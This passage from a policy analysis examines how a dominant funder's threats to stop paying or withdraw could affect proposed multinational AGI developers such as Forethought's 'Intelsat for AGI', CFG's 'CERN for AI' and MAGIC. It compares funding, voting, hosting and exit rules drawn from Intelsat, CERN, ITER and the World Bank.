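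The American return suggests that the exit achieved something. But the return depended on whether the United States judged that the organization had become less political, and the other members could not know in advance how much change would be enough. At the Postal Union, members could tell more easily whether the American demand had been met, because the United States wanted to set its own rates.

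### Memberships that are cheap to drop

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. The number is unprecedented, but only six of them meet the dataset's definition of an international organization. The United States belongs to about 90 such organizations. The six include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the rest are funds, forums or UN offices. The list also includes the UN University, which has no member states, so the United States cannot leave it.

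The United States had spent little on most of the bodies on the January list. It reported funding 160 international organizations in 2023 and has now left or said it will leave 22 of them, including the WHO and UNESCO, according to the Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support*. Those 22 received about $648 million, or 4% of reported US spending on international organizations in 2023. Without the WHO and UNESCO, the share falls below 1%. About two-thirds of the bodies on the January list do not appear in the 2023 funding report, although some received American money indirectly through the UN's regular budget.

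The United States has less to gain by threatening to leave a body to which it contributes little, even if that body's work is important. In the early 2010s, Canada similarly left the UN World Tourism Organization, the Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau as part of an effort to cut its deficit. A government that wants to save money, or to show voters that it is cutting waste, can drop small memberships without giving up much influence.

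The Trump administration kept the memberships that would be harder to replace. It did not announce an exit from the United Nations, where the United States has a Security Council veto, or from the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that opposition within the State Department and other agencies may have kept more organizations off the list of exits. They also think the administration may reverse some of the announced exits during their waiting periods, and that a later administration may rejoin other organizations on the list.

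The United States has cut much more money from organizations it still belongs to than from those it is leaving. The Center for Global Development reports that US funding commitments to the ten largest recipients other than NATO fell from about $11.1 billion in the 2023 fiscal year to $4.3 billion in 2025. That $6.8 billion cut is more than ten times what the United States spent in 2023 on all 22 organizations it is leaving.

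## What a large contributor could threaten in a joint AI developer

A joint AI developer would be an organization owned by several states that builds advanced AI. Under some proposals, no other laboratory could legally do so. A member that paid much of the cost could withhold money or leave, as the United States has done at UN agencies. Such a member might also supply the chips, control the buildings or regulate the companies doing the work. After leaving, it could try to build the same technology alone.

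### Three designs

Most of these plans aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would lead the project with eight other founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. The plan is tentative, and its author expects many details to be wrong.

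The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* lists European countries and trusted partners such as Canada as founders, but not the United States. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

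| | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The United States buys 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% and later investors up to 23% | The EU, member states and companies, €30–35 billion over three years | Members, in unstated proportions |
| Who votes | Governments, in proportion to their shares | National representatives, with supermajorities for strategic decisions | Not stated |
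| Who hosts | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries | A central secure site and computing hubs in several countries | A neutral country, such as Singapore |
| Who holds the models | The project owns them, and each founder keeps an encrypted part | The institution publishes, licenses or runs them, depending on the risk | The laboratory, on machines isolated from the internet |
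| Rule on unpaid contributions | None | None | None |
| Rule on withdrawal | None | None, but CERN's seven-year commitment is an inspiration | None |

Under Forethought's plan, the remaining 10% of the shares would go to countries "in good standing", those that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these. To pass one, it would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders and another 14.7% of the votes, almost exactly what those eight hold in total.

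The draft treaty attached to the plan is weaker because it requires two-thirds of the votes but not the separate agreement of the founders. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold at least 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone too.

None of the three plans explains what happens when a member stops paying or wants to leave. CFG's plan comes closest. Its institution could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it for serious breaches such as "deliberate obstruction", but it is unclear whether failing to pay would count as obstruction. Forethought's plan does not settle whether a departing member could keep its shares, its part of the encrypted models or the data centres on its territory. In a dispute with the United States,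 control of these assets could matter more than several years of contributions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a plan to prevent dangerous AI rather than build it, but it also includes dues. Members of its Executive Council would pay assessed contributions on a scale that the Council sets. Because the Council needs consensus for such decisions, any member could block a new scale.

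### Proposals since July 2026

In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards for advanced AI and make verification possible, but would not build AI. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

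A joint laboratory followed on 2 December, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, puts its initial resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million of this over five years. The seven governments also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most often used to train AI. That equals

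100,000,000 / 8,760 = about 11,400 chips running day and night.

By comparison, CFG wrote in early 2025 that companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000 advanced chips.

A consortium of the participating states will own the laboratory, which will hire its own researchers and choose its own projects. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the private contributions mix money, computing time and engineering help, and that the founders have not published each company's share. They also have not said how many hours each country will supply or where the machines will be. So EFAI may depend heavily on one contributor, possibly a company.

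EFAI has no monopoly, and it plans to work on subjects that private investors consider too far from profit, such as models of the physical world. A member that left would not break any ban by doing similar research at home.

### The sums involved

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital investment in the same year, which is about 210 times as much. The comparison is rough because the companies are buying assets they will own, while the UN mostly pays for staff and services. But it shows how much a government might have to contribute to a frontier AI project.

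Forethought estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and it wants the joint project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Even at $1 trillion, the American share of 52% would be $520 billion, nearly 700 times what the United States owes for the UN's regular budget in 2026. The other eight founders would together owe $150 billion, an average of almost $19 billion each, and could hardly cover the American share as well.

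The European plan is much cheaper, at €10–12 billion a year, but CFG still wants most of the initial €30–35 billion committed in advance. About €25 billion of that would go to data centres, and AI chips last about four years on average, so contributors would soon have to pay for replacements.

### A missing $40 billion

Take an invented developer with a budget of $100 billion a year, of which one member pays 40%. That member stops paying. Within a year the others replace half of the lost money, so the budget gap is

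0.40 × (1 − 0.50) = 20%, or $20 billion.

The others have raised their payments from $60 billion to $80 billion, an increase of a third. To close the gap completely, they would have to pay two-thirds more than the original $60 billion.

How much damage this does depends on how much the developer has already committed to spend. Suppose $70 billion of the budget is for chips on order, construction, electricity and salaries, which leaves $30 billion for new work. A gap of $20 billion would remove two-thirds of the new work. In the first months, before anyone has replaced any of the lost money, the shortfall would run at $40 billion a year. Cancelling all the new work would not cover that, so the developer would have to draw on reserves or break contracts.

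Late payment could also do lasting harm to a joint AI developer. The UN can pay troop-contributing countries a year late and eventually clear the debt. But if an AI developer's chips last four years and it normally replaces a quarter of them each year, it might lose a quarter of its computing power by missing a year of purchases. It could buy new chips when the money arrived, but competitors would have had an extra year to advance.

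If the monopoly succeeded, delay would be less dangerous because there would be no competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues want their proposed laboratory to pause whenever it cannot prove that its models are safe. A funding gap would slow work on the laboratory's most powerful models, but it would do more harm by forcing the laboratory to dismiss safety researchers or weaken its security.

### Chips and export licences

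A country that pays little could still have a lot of leverage if the developer needs its exports. Advanced AI chips depend on American designers such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands might own only about 2% of "Intelsat for AGI", but losing ASML's machines could matter more than losing 2% of the budget.

Forethought chose several founding members for its proposed joint project because they are part of the chip supply chain. It suggests that these countries could press the United States to join by threatening to withhold chips or lithography machines, or to sell them to China. Once the project began, they could make the same threats to win more votes or a larger share of the profits.

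Export controls work at different speeds. If a supplier stopped delivering chips, those already installed would keep running, so the developer would fall behind gradually. Cutting off lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because the machines affect which chips factories can make in future. A supplier would also lose sales to what might be its largest customer, whereas a large payer saves money when it withholds its contribution.

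The supplier does not have to be a member. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, although Taiwan could join later. European projects also depend heavily on foreign technology. When the seven countries launched EFAI, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). A European developer could still need an American export licence even if it paid all its bills itself.

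### Sites, power and staff

A government that hosts the data centres can cut off their electricity, refuse entry to foreign staff or seize the machines. If the member that pays 40% in the invented case also hosts half the computing power, the others could replace some of its money within a year but probably not its buildings and power supply. The developer might then have $80 billion but only half its machines.

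Forethought takes seriously the risk that the United States might take full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI. Its plan would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres. The other members could use these to deny the United States the data centres, but they would lose access themselves.

The switches could also give founders leverage. If any one founder could use them alone, even the smallest could demand a concession by threatening to stop the project. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk, but would also slow their response to a sudden takeover. The plan does not say which rule would apply.

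Anyone with enough suitable chips and a copy of a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run the model. Under Forethought's plan, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, if engineers can make such a system work. This would protect stored models better than running ones. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes that a full-sized model does not fit into the parts of today's chips that are hardest to steal from (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). A host that physically controls the machines might therefore be able to copy a running model.

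If a neutral country such as Singapore hosted MAGIC, the largest contributor would not also control the site, so it could not simply seize the laboratory. But Singapore would gain leverage of its own, and it would need imported chips. CFG suggests that countries hosting computing hubs could pay for the infrastructure themselves. This would help raise money, but a host that left could take both its contribution and its hub.

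Governments could also recall experts they had lent to the project, or forbid their citizens to work there. Losing a few people who understood the latest training methods might do more harm than losing the same share of the budget. MAGIC's scientists would sign agreements not to work on similar projects after leaving, but a government restarting its own programme would have little reason to enforce them in its courts.

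Brundage suggests dividing knowledge of the most valuable methods among different teams, so that one person who leaves or defects cannot take everything. He acknowledges that this could damage the working culture and make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. Dividing knowledge would also do little if a member controlled the company that employed all the teams. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies to develop the AI, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possibilities. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind has an American owner. If the United States left, it could order American companies to stop working for the other members.

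### Leaving in order to build AI alone

The United States is using bilateral health agreements to replace the WHO's services. No WHO rule forbids these agreements, and they do not stop the WHO from doing its own work.

A monopoly on advanced AI depends on every capable member giving up its own programme. Forethought's draft treaty prohibits members from training any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations unless the project approves. A state that left might no longer be bound by that limit and could resume the training that the treaty was meant to prevent. MAGIC would be just as vulnerable, because it relies on governments to make their own cloud-computing companies block large training runs, and a government that left could stop requiring this.

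The departing member could also spend its former contribution on a rival laboratory. In the invented case, the rival would have $40 billion a year, at least half the budget of the joint developer, which would have $60 billion at first and $80 billion after the other members increased their payments. Those members might then want to restart their own programmes, and the joint developer could lose its monopoly even if it survived.

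A threat to leave is more powerful if the departing member could also create a rival. In the earlier bargaining model, the other members refused a concession because they would lose 70 by making it and only 60 if the member left. If a rival made them lose another 50, for a total of 110, they would be better off conceding.

Few countries could convincingly threaten to leave a joint AI developer and compete with it. Brundage argues that a joint project with much more computing power than anyone else could stay ahead of small rivals even if those rivals ignored safety. A country without chips, engineers and large data centres would not become a serious competitor by leaving. The United States could become one, particularly if its companies had kept their staff and machines together while working for the joint project.

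The threat may also grow as the technology improves. A government that expected AGI within a year might see much more value in controlling it alone than one that expected decades of further research. Forethought argues that as AGI approached, other countries might fear losing all their power to whoever finished first, and it mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war as possible responses to an American project outside international control. Those dangers could deter the United States from leaving, or make other members concede more to keep it in.

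### Denying access to a member that leaves

A joint developer could also threaten a departing member, because it can withhold access to its models from a state that leaves or does not pay. The United States can still learn about some disease outbreaks that other countries report to the WHO, but it could not use a model that ran only on the joint developer's machines if the developer closed its account.

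Suppose membership is worth 100 a year to the largest payer and its contribution is 40, so staying is worth a net 60. A national AI programme would be worth 90 before subtracting the costs of leaving. The table gives invented values for those costs.

| What happens when the member leaves | Cost of leaving | Value of leaving | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses access to the models and must rebuild | 50 | 40 | No |
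| It keeps a copy of the latest model | 20 | 70 | Yes |
| It keeps a copy, but the others cut off its chips | 45 | 45 | No |
| It keeps a copy and can make most of its own chips | 25 | 65 | Yes |

A copy of the joint developer's models would gradually lose value if the developer kept improving them. But the copy would help a departing member during the months or years it took to build a new laboratory. A member that could rebuild within weeks would have less to fear from leaving, even without a copy.

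The developer's rules on sharing its models affect its bargaining power with a member that threatens to leave. CFG wants the European institution to publish its early models openly, license the weights of more dangerous ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers. The institution could not take published weights back from a former member. It could cancel a licence, but would have trouble proving that every copy had been deleted. It could cut off access immediately only for the most dangerous models. EFAI also promises open science, so a state that left might lose its say in choosing projects but still use much of the research.

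Forethought would make the penalty depend on what a country did after leaving. A non-member that did not train advanced models could still buy access to some of the project's models and receive a share of the profits. One that restarted its own programme could lose these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade. This gives a former member a reason to respect the ban. It also means that a country that mainly wants to stop paying, and has no plans for a rival laboratory, would lose less by leaving.

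Other plans would also restrict chips. MAGIC's members would ban exports of AI chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to states outside the agreement and to members that broke its rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes halting work on superhuman AI and would allow only parties to the treaty to own or operate the relevant chips.

The threat of these restrictions would deter the United States less than it would deter most countries, because the United States is the member most able to build AI alone. The other members could try to cut off TSMC's chips and ASML's machines, but American companies design many of the leading chips, and the United States already has large data centres. It could also retaliate by denying chips to the members that imposed the restrictions.

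### One dominant payer or several equal ones

A member is easier to replace when the members share the cost more evenly. The figures in this table are for a hypothetical budget of $100 billion, if the remaining members replace half of any lost funding.

| Largest payer's share | Money lost if it leaves | Gap after half is replaced | Increase in others' payments needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
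| 52%, as in "Intelsat for AGI" | $52 billion | $26 billion | 108% |
| 40%, as in the invented case | $40 billion | $20 billion | 67% |
| One of three equal payers | $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion | 50% |
| One of four equal payers | $25 billion | $12.5 billion | 33% |

The last column measures the increase from what the others paid before the exit. Assuming the same replacement rate in every case probably makes the project dominated by one contributor look more resilient than it would be. To replace half of the lost money, the remaining governments would have to raise their contributions by a sixth in the four-payer case and by about half in the 52% case, and they are more likely to agree to the smaller increase.

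Equal shares do not make departures less likely. Suppose each of four equal payers has a separate 10% chance of leaving over some period. The chance that at least one leaves is

1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 34%.

If a project has one dominant payer with the same 10% chance of leaving, large departures are rarer but more damaging. That project has a 10% chance of losing more than half its money. The project with four equal payers has about a 5% chance of losing at least half its budget, because two or more payers would have to leave. The real chance might be higher, since one country's departure could encourage another's.

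If major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, none of the four equal payers could block them alone, while the United States could under Forethought's plan. But no member could make ordinary decisions alone, so the project might move more slowly. CFG worries that national governments would use influence over funding to favour their own industries. Four large payers could each demand a data centre or contracts for domestic companies, and a concession to one would strengthen the others' claims.

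It is also hard to find three or four governments that could each pay $25 billion or more a year and would trust one another enough to share the results. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two leading AI powers back a single laboratory. If they split the cost equally, either could remove half the budget by leaving, and its departure would probably restart the race that the laboratory was meant to end. Knowing that the other could do the same might restrain both.

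A coalition without the United States or China would be easier to balance. Public AI (2025) describes a proposed "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory for places such as Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. No member would have to dominate it. But the coalition could not stop either country from developing AI, so the laboratory would compete with them and could not offer its members the protection of a worldwide monopoly.

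### Influence as the price of joining

Forethought defends the American majority as a concession needed to get the United States to join at all. It thinks the United States would otherwise probably develop AGI alone or through its own companies, leaving other governments with even less influence. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that letting the United States "call the shots day to day" would still secure most of the benefits of an international project, as long as the other countries had real influence over a few major decisions.

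The United States would also gain from other members, who would share the cost, provide skilled staff and help secure its supply of chips. Weighted voting, which Congress demanded at the UN in 1985, could remove one reason large contributors threaten international organizations, because the biggest contributor could not lose an ordinary budget vote.

But a majority on ordinary decisions does not prevent threats over major ones. The other founders could refuse to approve a release they considered unsafe, or insist that the AI should not be loyal to any one country. The United States might then threaten to leave and take its money, its companies and half the computing power with it. The other founders' formal right to refuse would protect them only if they could manage without the United States.

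The United States might also demand better terms after everyone has joined, much as it won a lower share of the UN budget in 2000. Before the project begins, the other countries can still keep their own laboratories, sell chips elsewhere or form a group to negotiate together, as Forethought recommends. Once they have closed their programmes and spent billions on shared data centres, leaving will be harder for them. If the United States keeps its companies and machines in working order, it may be able to leave almost as easily as before.

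American control may still be worth accepting if the only alternative is an unchecked American project. That depends on whether the other members receive something they can keep if the partnership fails, such as working data centres on their own territory, usable copies of the models, or staff who know how to continue the research. Voting rights alone would not let them continue without the United States.

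## Funding and exit rules that could withstand such threats

The founders of a joint AI developer could write rules that keep money coming in when a member stops paying, or that penalize a member for defaulting or leaving. Other organizations have used most of these rules, and their experience gives some idea of how much each would help against a member that pays 40% of the budget.

### Earned revenue and shares tied to use

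Intelsat, the satellite organization on which Forethought models its plan, earned most of its own money. Governments founded it in 1964 and ran it until 2001. Each government named an investor, usually the state telephone company, to supply capital and sell the service at home. The United States chose a private company, Comsat.

Under Intelsat's operating agreement, an investor that accounted for 10% of satellite use supplied 10% of the capital. Intelsat recalculated these shares every March. Investors whose share had risen then paid those whose share had fallen, based on the book value of the assets (original cost minus depreciation and debts). If the book value was $1 billion, an investor whose share fell from 40% to 30% received $100 million.

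Users also paid charges, which Intelsat set to cover its running costs, repay investors' capital over time and give them a return. If the charges fell short, the board could use operating funds, borrow, or ask investors for more capital. In 2000 Intelsat had revenue of $1.1 billion and net income of $504 million, according to SpaceNews. As long as customers kept paying, Intelsat could pay its staff even if a member withheld capital. A member that left would also have given up a profitable investment, whereas UN dues earn no return.

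American control of Intelsat declined over time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a temporary agreement that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. Important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For some of those decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

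Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any one governor to 40% of the board's votes and divided any excess equally among the other governors. It also let the board pass a decision if all but three governors agreed, whatever their shares. A member with 40% could therefore prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three other governors to join it to stop a nearly united board. By 1996 Comsat's investment share had fallen to 19%, according to GAO, though it was still the largest.

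A joint AI developer could earn money by selling access to its models. CFG expects its European institution to supplement members' contributions with licence fees and rent from computing power. How much this helps depends on where the customers are. Let s be a member's share of contributions, e the part of the budget that comes from customers, and m the part of that revenue that comes from the member's own market. If the member stops paying and also bars its residents from buying, the developer loses

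s × (1 − e) + m × e

as a share of its budget. In the $100 billion case, suppose customers provide $20 billion and the 40% member pays 40% of the rest, or $32 billion. If 40% of sales are also in its territory, it can take away another $8 billion, for a total of $40 billion. The developer is then no safer than it was without any revenue. If only 10% of sales are there, the loss is $34 billion.

Voting shares tied to use might not limit American power at first either, because the United States would probably be one of the heaviest users. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AGI project also starts with temporary terms and promises permanent ones within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. In the early 1970s the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations and send traffic through the satellites, but a member that already controlled AGI might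 have much less reason to give up votes.

### Rivals and access to the American market

Intelsat's financial rules did not prevent its largest member from encouraging competitors. A government that wanted a separate international satellite system had to consult the organization about technical compatibility and the risk of significant economic harm, but the other members could only make recommendations in response.

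Reagan (1984) declared in *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* that separate satellite systems were "required in the national interest" and said the United States would consult Intelsat about them. Hecker (2005) told Congress in *Telecommunications* that PanAmSat, the first commercial company to attempt a global system, began launching satellites in 1988. Within a decade Intelsat had several such competitors, and fibre-optic cables were taking some of its telephone traffic.

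The United States then used access to its market to press Intelsat to privatize. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) describes a bill that would have barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatized. If Intelsat missed the deadline or failed to meet the bill's criteria, the United States would have had to withdraw. The law Congress passed in 2000 tied American licences to privatization, and the U.S. Code's *47 USC 763* gives a deadline of 1 April 2001. Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company in July 2001.

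The change had causes besides American pressure. GAO's *Competition in International Satellite Communications* reports that many of Intelsat's investors thought its public duties and intergovernmental structure made it hard to compete. They also received shares in the new company in proportion to their investment. But the episode is a warning for a joint AI developer that hopes to protect itself by earning its own money. A member that regulates the developer's biggest market can demand changes without withholding dues, and can weaken a monopoly by licensing a rival without leaving the organization.

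### Dues fixed by treaty

CERN, the European physics laboratory, relies on dues that its convention sets in proportion to national income. The convention also barred members from leaving during its first seven years. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the board of a network of European AI laboratories, credit the convention with giving CERN stable funding for projects that last decades. They add that CERN takes only public money, which protects its decisions from private interests.

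Spain left CERN in 1969, largely to save money, and returned in 1983. The laboratory managed without it, but Spain had been a small contributor. Britain posed a more serious test in 1985, when a review for its government, led by the biologist John Kendrew, recommended staying in CERN but spending about a quarter less on particle physics. CERN's members commissioned an outside review of how the laboratory was run, and Britain remained.

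Britain's alternatives to CERN membership were poor, since leaving would have meant giving up much of its work in particle physics or paying for access to another accelerator. CERN also has no dominant payer, as Germany, the largest, contributes about a fifth.

Dues scaled to national income would spread the burden more evenly in some AI projects than in others. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would still pay more than half, because its economy is larger than those of the other eight founders combined. A European project would depend less on one country, although Germany would probably pay the most. If a treaty sets the dues, members don't have to renegotiate their contributions every year, but a parliament can still refuse to provide the money.

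### Contributions in kind

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The European Union, which hosts it, bears about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six members (China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) bear about 9% each. Members provide most of their contributions as components, which they make at home and ship to the site. This gives their own companies work and therefore a reason to lobby against cuts.

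That support has not always been enough. The United States left the ITER design project in the late 1990s, after Congress stopped funding it, and rejoined in 2003. ITER's treaty took effect in October 2007. Two months later Congress provided about $11 million for the American contribution in 2008, instead of the $160 million the administration had requested.

A missing component can do more damage than the same amount of missing cash because other equipment may be useless without it. Imagine a data centre with $20 billion of AI chips that last four years. One member has promised electrical equipment worth $100 million but delivers it six months late. The chips lose 1/48 of their useful life each month, so the delay wastes

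$20 billion × 6/48 = $2.5 billion,

or 25 times the value of the missing equipment. If the member had withheld $100 million in cash instead, the developer could have postponed something less urgent. The calculation assumes that the chips have already arrived and that nobody else can supply the electrical equipment in time.

Forethought's draft treaty would let members contribute services or products as well as money. For a joint AI developer, these might include chips, electricity, buildings or staff. Members could then offer what they are best at producing, but each would also control something the others need. The developer could reduce this dependence by finding a second supplier for essential parts, taking delivery early and holding spares. Some parts, perhaps including the necessary lithography machines, are made by only one company, so a contract requiring two suppliers would not work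 for them.

### Reserves and endowments

A reserve protects an organization from a sudden loss only if members pay into it before the dispute. The larger version is an endowment, a fund that pays for the work out of its investment returns. The fund it would take is

annual spending / annual return after inflation.

At a 4% return, it would take an endowment of $2.5 trillion to fund a $100 billion annual budget, or $1 trillion to replace only the contribution of the member that pays 40%. Governments are unlikely to set aside that much, and if they could, they might prefer to spend it on computing power immediately.

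A reserve that the developer expects to use up is more realistic. A reserve of $40 billion could replace the largest contribution for one year. If members funded it in proportion to their dues, the member that pays 40% of dues would supply $16 billion and could forfeit that money if it left.

If the developer kept its reserve in American banks, the United States could freeze the money during a dispute. Holding it in several countries and currencies would make that harder, although the United States might still pressure foreign banks that need access to dollars.

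### Callable capital and borrowing

Callable capital is money that members are legally bound to provide if the organization calls for it. The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, has received only a small part of its members' capital in cash. Members have promised to pay the rest if the Bank cannot repay its lenders. If one member fails to pay, the Bank can ask the others for more, up to the amount each has promised. The Bank has never called for this money, but the promise helps it borrow cheaply.

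A former member remains liable for capital calls connected with loans that the Bank made before the member left. Without that rule, members would have a reason to leave as soon as the Bank got into trouble, when it would most need their money.

Callable capital would not work as easily for a joint AI developer. The World Bank lends to governments that usually repay, and it cannot use callable capital for ordinary expenses. An AI developer would want to call on members whenever a large payer defaulted, so it might need the money much more often, and some parliaments might refuse to provide it. Members could make their promise more reliable by authorizing the spending when they joined and depositing notes that the developer could cash without another vote.

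Borrowing can turn a sudden loss into smaller payments over several years. If the developer borrowed $20 billion at 5% interest and repaid it in four equal annual instalments, each payment would be about $5.6 billion:

$20 billion × 0.05 / (1 − 1.05<sup>−4</sup>) = $5.64 billion.

Four years is a sensible limit for a loan that pays for chips, since the chips would be nearly worthless after that. Lenders would want to know who would repay them if another member left. They might demand higher interest, or refuse to lend, unless the remaining governments guaranteed the debt. Intelsat could borrow for its activities only in exceptional circumstances, and its loans counted towards a limit on total capital that started at $500 million.

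### A ceiling on any member's share

The UN limits the share of its regular budget that any one member pays, while Intelsat limited any one member's votes. Limiting votes reduces the largest contributor's control over decisions, but the organization would still lose the same revenue if that member left. The organization depends less on that member if it limits payments instead, but then other members have to pay more or the budget has to shrink.

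In the AI case, the 40% member pays $40 billion and the others pay $60 billion. Suppose the founders limit any member to 25%, and the others cannot pay more. The total budget T must then satisfy

0.25 × T + $60 billion = T,

which gives $80 billion. The largest member pays $20 billion. If it leaves, the developer still has $60 billion, exactly as it would have had without the ceiling.

The ceiling therefore reduces the disruption, since the developer has to cut its spending by a quarter rather than by 40%. But the developer gives up $20 billion a year while relations are good. If it needs a larger budget to stay ahead of competitors, the ceiling could weaken it more reliably than the threat the ceiling was meant to prevent. The founders could instead accept the full $40 billion and put everything above the ceiling into reserves and equipment, so that salaries and other regular costs would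 not depend on it.

### Who pays a departing member's share

When an investor left Intelsat, the agreement spread its share over the others in proportion to what they already held. In an AI project where one member has 40% and another 15%, the smaller member's share after the exit would be

15 / (100 − 40) = 25%.

Its payments would rise by two-thirds if the budget stayed the same. That could make it want to leave too, and the remaining members would then face another increase. The WHO avoided this problem in 2025 by budgeting without the American dues, but it had to do less work.

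Intelsat's investors received benefits for taking a larger share, including a bigger claim on its assets and profits. A joint AI developer could similarly transfer a defaulter's votes and equity to the members that covered its payments. It could also limit the automatic increase in the other members' payments to a third, which would raise their total from $60 billion to at most $80 billion. Any further increase would need their agreement.

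Having other members cover unpaid dues works best when only one member defaults. If a recession leaves several governments short of money, the members that are supposed to cover the dues may be unable to pay as well.

### Losing votes and access within months

Intelsat charged interest on late payments and automatically suspended any investor with a capital contribution three months overdue. A suspended investor kept all its obligations. If it still had not paid after another three months, the other investors could vote to treat it as having left.

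The UN's penalty takes far longer, and in 1964 most governments avoided applying it to the Soviet Union. When suspension is automatic, governments do not have to start a confrontation with a powerful country, because that country has to persuade them to make an exception.

Members of a joint AI developer would probably care more about losing access to its models than about losing a vote. In the earlier example, the largest payer valued membership at 100 a year and contributed 40. If nearly all that value comes from access, and the developer cuts off access after three months, that member saves 40 by withholding a full year's payment but loses about 75. Withholding would then make sense only if the member expected the others to give in quickly or could get similar AI elsewhere.

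Intelsat's penalty was milder because a government could give up its membership without giving up the service. Under the treaty, every user paid the same rate for a given type of service (Intelsat, 1972). In an estimate printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, the Congressional Budget Office said that Comsat could probably keep selling Intelsat's services to Americans even if the United States withdrew. An AI developer that wanted to use access to deter defaults would have to treat former members worse than current ones.

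Cutting off a government could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. If hospitals or power companies in that country relied on the models, the developer might hesitate to act, and other members might press for exemptions. The developer could exempt a short list of essential services in advance, though the defaulting government would benefit from those services too.

### What a member owes and keeps when it leaves

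Treaties differ widely in what they ask of a departing member.

| Treaty | When a member can leave | What it still owes | What it takes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Three months after notice, with votes lost at once | Its share of contracts approved before the notice | The book value of its investment, paid over several years, and rights it has already acquired |
| CERN | After the first seven years, at the end of the financial year following notice | Dues until the exit takes effect | Its scientists' knowledge |
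| ITER | After the first ten years, but the host may not leave | Its full share of construction costs | Its engineers' experience in making components |
| World Bank | As soon as the Bank receives notice | Possible calls on loans made before the exit | A repayment for its shares, once the Bank has settled its claims |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months after notice | Nothing | Its reactors, materials and knowledge |

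A long notice period gives the remaining members time to find money and equipment, but only if the departing member keeps paying. The United States stopped funding the WHO on the day it gave notice. A member leaving a joint AI developer could also use a long notice period to copy research and move staff into its own programme. Intelsat took away a member's votes as soon as that member gave notice, and the developer could cut off access to new research at the same time.

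In principle, it would help if members still owed their share of existing commitments after leaving. If the $100 billion developer had committed $70 billion to chips, construction and salaries, the departing 40% member would owe $28 billion under Intelsat's rule. But no court can easily make a major power pay, as the American debts to the UN and the WHO show. The developer would be safer if it already held something valuable that belonged to that member.

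Capital that a member forfeits on leaving could serve this purpose. Suppose the developer buys $50 billion of chips every year and each lasts four years. At the end of a year its chips have a book value of

$50 billion × (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) = $75 billion,

of which the 40% member's share is $30 billion. That is less than one year of its contributions, even though it has spent $80 billion on these chips over the four years. A satellite or a power station would keep its value for longer and so give its owners a stronger reason to stay.

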